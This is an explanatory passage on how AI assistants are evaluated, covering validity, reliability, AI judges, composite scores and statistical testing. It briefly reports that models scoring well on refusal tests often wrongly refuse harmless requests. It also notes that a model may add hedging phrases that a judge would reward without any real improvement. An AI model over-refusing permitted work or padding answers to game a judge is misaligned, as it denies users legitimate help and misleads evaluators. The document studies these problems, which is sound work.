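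Some findings may still hold after the AI tested has changed. If nurses catch more errors when they make their own assessment before seeing the AI assistant's, that may remain true even if an update changes the assistant's error rate. The hospital could then keep the procedure and repeat only the cheaper tests.

### When to test the AI alone

Kulveit and colleagues think some systems, such as self-driving cars, need thorough testing on their own. But some of these cars rely on a driver to take over when the system reaches its limits, and testing that handover requires a person.

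Testing an AI alone can also make it look safer than it is. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of testing whether an AI could help someone design a biological weapon. A person might combine the AI's answers with their own knowledge, so testing the AI alone could greatly underestimate the danger.

For most assistants, a test of the AI alone is a useful first check. If the triage assistant can't recognise emergencies in old cases with known outcomes, the hospital has no reason to ask nurses to try it. The school can find out in an afternoon whether its assistant will write a whole essay on request. After each update, both can repeat the checks to see whether anything has got worse. They should use these checks to reject unsuitable assistants, not to choose the best of the rest.

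## Measurement problems when several things are measured

A school may want pupils to explain at least 80 per cent of the suggestions they accept. It then has to decide what counts as an explanation, and two teachers may mark the same answer differently. Each additional measure raises similar questions. Combining the measures, testing them for statistical significance or attaching rewards to them creates more problems.

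### From a word to a measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its designers say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of software that American health programmes use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that those who needed the most care would cost the most. But a patient with poor access to doctors costs less than an equally ill patient with good access. Only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the fault by comparing the health of Black and white patients with similar predicted costs, and found that it differed.

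Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into steps in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. An evaluator starts with everything people might mean by a word and narrows it to an explicit definition, which states what to observe and how to combine the observations. The evaluator then builds an instrument, such as a questionnaire or a set of marking rules, collects measurements and checks them. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator picks the groups and lists patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Members of those groups can then object that the list leaves something out, for instance calling disabled people "inspirational". This is much harder if the definition exists only inside a computer program.

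Suppose a hospital wants to measure nurses' trust in an assistant that suggests how urgently patients need care. Trust could mean how competent nurses think the assistant is, how much they like it, or how readily they act on its suggestions. The hospital cares most about what nurses do, so it might define trust as willingness to follow a suggestion without checking it. The instrument could be a computer log of practice cases that shows how often each nurse accepts a suggestion without opening the patient's notes.

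Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity to check. The last column applies them to the hospital's invented measure.

| Aspect | Question | Check on the log of unopened notes |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Ask senior nurses whether the high scorers surprise them |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Ask whether nurses skip the notes from haste instead of trust |
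| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare it with ratings by trained observers |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Make sure it does not simply follow workload |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | See whether high scorers miss more of the assistant's errors |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know? | See whether scores fall after the assistant makes an obvious mistake |
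| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Watch for nurses who open the notes without reading them |

Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if one of them is already sound. American courts use software to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and one program counts a new arrest as reoffending. Its estimates would probably agree with those of any other program that did the same, but both would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes.

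"Autonomy" needs the same treatment. Economides and colleagues include it in their definition of psychological competence, along with accurate reasoning and emotional stability. A soothing answer could improve a user's mood without correcting a mistaken belief, so an evaluator would have to score these parts separately. A school evaluating its writing assistant might define autonomy as the pupil choosing the essay's argument. It could collect the notes pupils write before opening the assistant and count how often the essay keeps the argument in them. Teachers could check this by asking pupils to defend their essays aloud, which should be easier for those who chose their own argument. The count would wrongly penalise a pupil who changed her mind for a good reason, so teachers would also need to ask pupils why their arguments changed.

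Ready-made questionnaires save work, but they divide concepts in different ways, so two hospitals that both report a score for "trust" may have measured different things. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) splits trust in AI into cognitive trust, with 18 questions, and affective trust, with nine. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) splits it into four components, including perceived risk. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people's views of an AI's benevolence and of its integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers could not treat them as separate qualities, although the underlying theory did.

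### What benchmarks with the same name have in common

Many AI benchmarks either don't define what they measure or use a contested definition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2 per cent included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Evidence of validity was included for 53.4 per cent, but sometimes this was only the designers' suggestion that their tasks captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

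A test can start from a good definition of the skill it measures and still use poorly chosen questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Donald Campbell, who warned that pressure corrupts indicators, also proposed a test of validity with Donald Fiske in 1959. The test involves measuring several concepts, each by several methods. Scores for one concept should agree whatever the method, and scores for different concepts should not agree just because they share a method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks presented as measuring similar things and compared their rankings of the models.

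Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, so a buyer who sees high scores on both has probably learned only one thing about the model. But safety benchmarks presented as measures of the same thing, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated faults.

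They also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may measure reasoning instead. One question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

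Tests of refusal and over-refusal were more successful. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, so the second score gave evaluators information that the first could not.

### Whether a score means the same each time and for everyone

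A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model based on his pupils' test scores rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability seldom changes that much in a year, so the score was probably unreliable. But a score can also change because the thing being measured has changed. This happens often with AI systems, because a developer may update the model between two tests.

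Unreliable measures also make real relationships look weaker. Suppose two qualities have a correlation of 0.8, but half of the variance in the scores for each is random error. The scores will have a correlation of only 0.4. This could explain some of the disagreement between safety benchmarks.

Questionnaire designers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly answers to different questions correlate. It reached 0.98 for cognitive trust in "Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively". High values are easy to get with a long questionnaire. Eighteen questions whose answers have an average correlation of only 0.3 would have an alpha of 0.89. Alpha also doesn't show what the questions measure, or whether the same person would give the same answers next month.

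A scale can be reliable within each of two groups and still give a false comparison between them. Researchers often describe an answer by a straight line:

answer = a + b × trust

The constant a is the answer a person would give with zero trust, and b is how much the answer rises with each point of trust. If b is the same in two countries, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether people who trust AI more also use it more. To compare average levels of trust, they also need a to be the same. Suppose people in both countries have a trust of 3 and b is 1, but a is 0 in one country and 0.5 in the other, where people agree more readily with survey statements. The average answers will be 3 and 3.5, even though trust is the same.

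This problem is common in research on attitudes to AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. The slopes matched, but treating the starting points as equal lowered a standard index of fit by 0.015, somewhat more than the usual limit of 0.01. The researchers advise some caution in comparing national averages. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, which compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, the index fell by 0.023 to 0.061 on every scale. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) raises the same doubt about a scale of trust in scientists across 56 countries and regions.

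Factors other than language can also make a scale less comparable between groups. "Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI" found its scale comparable between men and women but only partly comparable between nationalities, while "Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)" found only partly comparable starting points for men and women. In "Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale", which measured people's confidence in using AI, even the slopes differed between people who knew little about AI and people who knew more, and some slopes were negative for those who knew little. A company that gave this questionnaire to staff before and after AI training could misread the results, because the training might change what the answers mean as well as how confident people are.

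Self-reports and records can also disagree, and neither is always right. Developers in METR's first trial felt faster but were slower when timed. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. Averaging more profiles would not remove this error, which would also distort any comparison between the sexes.

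Records also contain errors. A British benefits system calculated people's monthly income from their recorded wages. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could have both payments fall in one assessment period, and the system would wrongly treat these real payments as a monthly income of £2,000. A log of AI use can mislead in similar ways if an employee also uses a private account or leaves an agent running overnight. When reports and logs differ, an evaluator should first check whether they cover the same tools and period, then watch a few people at work to find the cause.

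### AI judges and simulated users in place of people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have an AI judge score an assistant's answers. For the 83.3 per cent agreement between ImpactBench's judge and outside experts, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

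Their kappa of 0.667 implies that the judge and the experts would have agreed half the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was two-thirds of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

Human experts do not agree perfectly either. When two reviewers in Bean, Kearns and colleagues' project independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a similar scale. On a question with two possible answers, they would agree about 76 per cent of the time. This score and the AI judge's come from different tasks, so they do not show that the AI judge is better than a person. But some of the disagreement between a judge and experts may arise on questions where experts also disagree with each other.

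*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to AI judges, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Suppose a judge makes random errors, failing a sixth of good cases and passing a sixth of bad ones, whichever model it is judging. A model that behaves well 80 per cent of the time will score 70 per cent, and one that behaves well half the time will score 50 per cent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, but the order is still right, and an evaluator who knows the error rate can correct for it.

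Errors that favour one model are worse. If two models both behave well 70 per cent of the time, but the judge misses a third of one model's failures because it writes fluently, that model will score 80 per cent. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a model may add "I may be wrong" to its answers without being any better at detecting its errors, so a judge that gives credit for such phrases would reward the wording. To find such errors, evaluators need to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for each model, which requires many more human ratings than a single overall comparison.

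Using one AI judge for several measures can make them look more alike than they are. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge predicted how similarly they ranked models. Whether they measured the same concept added nothing to the prediction. Few concepts have benchmarks in every format, however, so the effects of concept and format are hard to separate completely. ImpactBench used one judge to score both helpful and harmful behaviour, and the two sets of scores ranked ten models almost identically. The models may really have been consistent, but the judge may also have contributed to the agreement.

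Simulated users can differ substantially from the people they replace. In the trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than the human participants did. They also did best in different scenarios from the humans, so subtracting a fixed amount from their scores would not correct the difference. Experts inside the ImpactBench project tested the face validity of its simulated users by rating how realistic they seemed, but a convincing conversation may still differ from what a real teenager would have typed.

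Economides and colleagues consider evidence of real users' behaviour essential for validating simulated users. An evaluator can save money by using a simulation after checking it against a sample of real people doing the same task. The evaluator has to repeat the check for each new group of users, because a simulation that behaves like adults may not behave like children.

### Combining measures

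The system that scores best on one sound measure may not score best on another. In this invented example, evaluators scored three assistants out of 100 for accuracy and for how much skill their users keep when working without help.

| Assistant | Accuracy | Skill retained | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 78 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| C | 80 | 55 | 67.5 | 72.5 |

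B wins with equal weights, and A wins when accuracy counts for 0.7. If w is the weight on accuracy, A and B tie when:

90w + 50(1 − w) = 75w + 70(1 − w)

This gives w = 20/35, or about 0.57. A leads by 15 points on accuracy and B leads by 20 points on skill, so the choice depends on whether a point of accuracy is worth more than 1.33 points of skill. A hospital can discuss that question more easily than a weight of 0.57.

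The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. If guessing would get 50 per cent of the cases right, an evaluator might rescale accuracy so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100, which gives A 80 points and B 50. With equal weights, A now wins by 65 to 60, although only the scale has changed. Random error can also exceed the gap between composite scores. If each original score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between A and B with equal weights also has a standard error of 3, which is more than B's lead of 2.5 on the original scale.

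The parts of a composite score do not have to be correlated. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five distinct indicators. A baby can do badly on one and well on the rest, and the total is still useful because each indicator matters for the same decision. Manheim adds that a composite can be a compromise between people who disagree about goals, since each side gets some of the measures it wants.

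Combining results from different groups of people or cases can reverse a comparison. Suppose one assistant is right in 95 per cent of simple cases and 70 per cent of complex ones, while a rival is right in 93 per cent and 65 per cent. The first is better at both, but if four-fifths of its cases are complex and four-fifths of the rival's are simple, it scores 75 per cent overall and the rival scores 87.4. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Manheim cites a comparison of American school systems in which some diverse areas did worse overall but better for every group of pupils.

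Evaluators can avoid weights by publishing a profile that lists each result separately. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend this approach, which might show that one model is more accurate than another but worse at estimating its own uncertainty. Sometimes a profile is enough to choose between two assistants. An assistant that scored 70 for accuracy and 65 for skill would be worse than B on both, so nobody who cared only about these two measures would choose it. If each assistant is better on a different measure, the buyer still has to decide how much each measure matters.

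Minimum levels can select an assistant that no set of weights would. If a hospital requires at least 78 for accuracy and 52 for skill, A fails on skill, B fails on accuracy, and only C is left. No weights would put C first, because it beats B only when accuracy has a weight above 0.75 and beats A only when that weight is below 0.33. A buyer who wants a balanced assistant may therefore be better off with minimum levels. However, a small difference in score can then decide the choice. A would pass if its skill score were 52 instead of 50, and with a standard error of 3 points that could happen by chance.

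Some evaluators combine ranks instead of scores so that they don't have to choose a scale. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining ranks can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The method must always produce a consistent ranking, whatever the separate rankings are. If every measure puts X above Y, the result must too. The order of X and Y must depend only on how the measures rank those two. No single measure may decide every comparison on its own.

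The third condition often fails in practice. Suppose X beats Y on three of five measures and loses on the other two. A leaderboard that gives one point for each win puts X ahead, 3 to 2. A third competitor, Z, then joins and comes last on the three measures X won, and between Y and X on the other two. If the leaderboard now gives two points for first place and one for second, X gets 6 and Y gets 7. Y now leads, although neither X nor Y has changed and Z is worse than Y on every measure.

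Arrow's theorem does not show that overall rankings are meaningless or that a single measure would be better. Letting one measure settle every comparison violates the theorem's fourth condition. The theorem also doesn't cover weighted scores, which use the size of each difference as well as the order. Evaluators who use weighted scores still have to justify the weights, and they can't do so from the theorem.

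### Many tests and few participants

Each extra measure is another chance to be misled by luck. A statistical test at the 5 per cent level reports a difference one time in 20 when there is none. If an evaluator runs ten independent tests on an assistant that changes nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The chance is lower when the measures tend to rise and fall together, since their results partly overlap. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Running each of ten tests at 0.5 per cent brings the overall chance back to about 5 per cent, but it requires a larger study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, an evaluator needs about 390 people in each of two groups at the 5 per cent level, and about 670 at the 0.5 per cent level. Naming one main measure before the study begins avoids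 most of this increase, as long as the evaluator treats surprising results on the other measures as leads to follow up.

If an assistant has to reach a minimum level on all ten tests, a single lucky result won't get it approved, so the stricter level isn't needed. But a good assistant may fail by bad luck. If it meets all ten standards and each test independently has an 80 per cent chance of confirming this, it passes all ten only 11 per cent of the time. To raise that to 80 per cent, each test needs a 98 per cent chance of success and more than twice as many people. This is a strong reason to keep the list of minimum levels short.

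Studies in schools and hospitals need even more participants, because people in the same class or ward resemble each other. If differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in pupils' marks, and each class has 25 pupils, each group needs about 1,330 pupils, or 53 classes, instead of 390 pupils. Testing the same people with and without AI requires far fewer participants. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 160 people are enough in total, instead of 780. But this design doesn't suit a study of lost skill, because people can't be tested as non-users once they have used the AI.

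Benchmarks that test AI without human participants still use a sample of questions, so their scores are subject to sampling error. Of the benchmarks that Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed, only 16 per cent used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results.

### Whether more measures are harder to game

Manheim argues for adding measures even when they are crude. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing. The hours pupils spend on art are a poor measure of what they learn, but recording them gives the school a reason to keep the lessons. Different measures can also require different behaviour, which makes it harder to raise all of them without doing the work.

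That protection fails if one trick raises every measure. A school that cheats on mathematics tests can also cheat on science tests. Adding tests also takes time from teaching. Complicated composites are harder for staff to game, but Manheim points out that it is also harder for their designers to see how someone might game them. England's star ratings used about 50 kinds of indicator, but hospitals still gamed some of the few that counted most.

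The effect of using several measures depends a lot on who chooses which results to report. A supplier has to do well on every measure if the buyer fixes the list and publishes all the results. With ten measures, a supplier that chooses what to report has ten chances to find a flattering result.

Manheim advises designers to imagine how they would game a measure themselves before adopting it, and to add conditions that prevent the most likely tricks. But designers should not prescribe how people work. For example, a school that counts teachers' classroom hours discourages them from planning lessons, but if it also counted planning hours, teachers could no longer decide how to divide their time.

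Designers can also choose at random which measures to use. A company might announce ten measures and draw three at the end of the year. A team that has gamed only one has a 30 per cent chance of gaining from it. The draw leaves less room for favouritism than a manager's choice would, but staff may think it unfair when the measures they worked hardest on aren't drawn. Human judgement is another safeguard. Programmers who rate each other's work can mark down quick, careless code that would score well on a count, although they may also flatter colleagues or undermine rivals when bonuses are limited.

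Manheim also recommends setting a standard to reach instead of a number to maximise, which reduces the pressure once people have reached it. Limits can become targets too. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have worked more than before.

Much of this advice rests on examples and reasoning, because few researchers have compared these designs in experiments. Manheim accepts that some goals are better left unmeasured, and that a measure can be useful even when no reward is attached to it. A manager can use performance figures to decide who gets a bonus, or to find struggling employees and ask stronger colleagues to help them. The second use gives people less reason to cheat, but it may not last. For example, researchers found that a reading check for six-year-olds in British schools was useful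 for spotting children at risk of falling behind, but officials soon began using it to judge teachers and schools.
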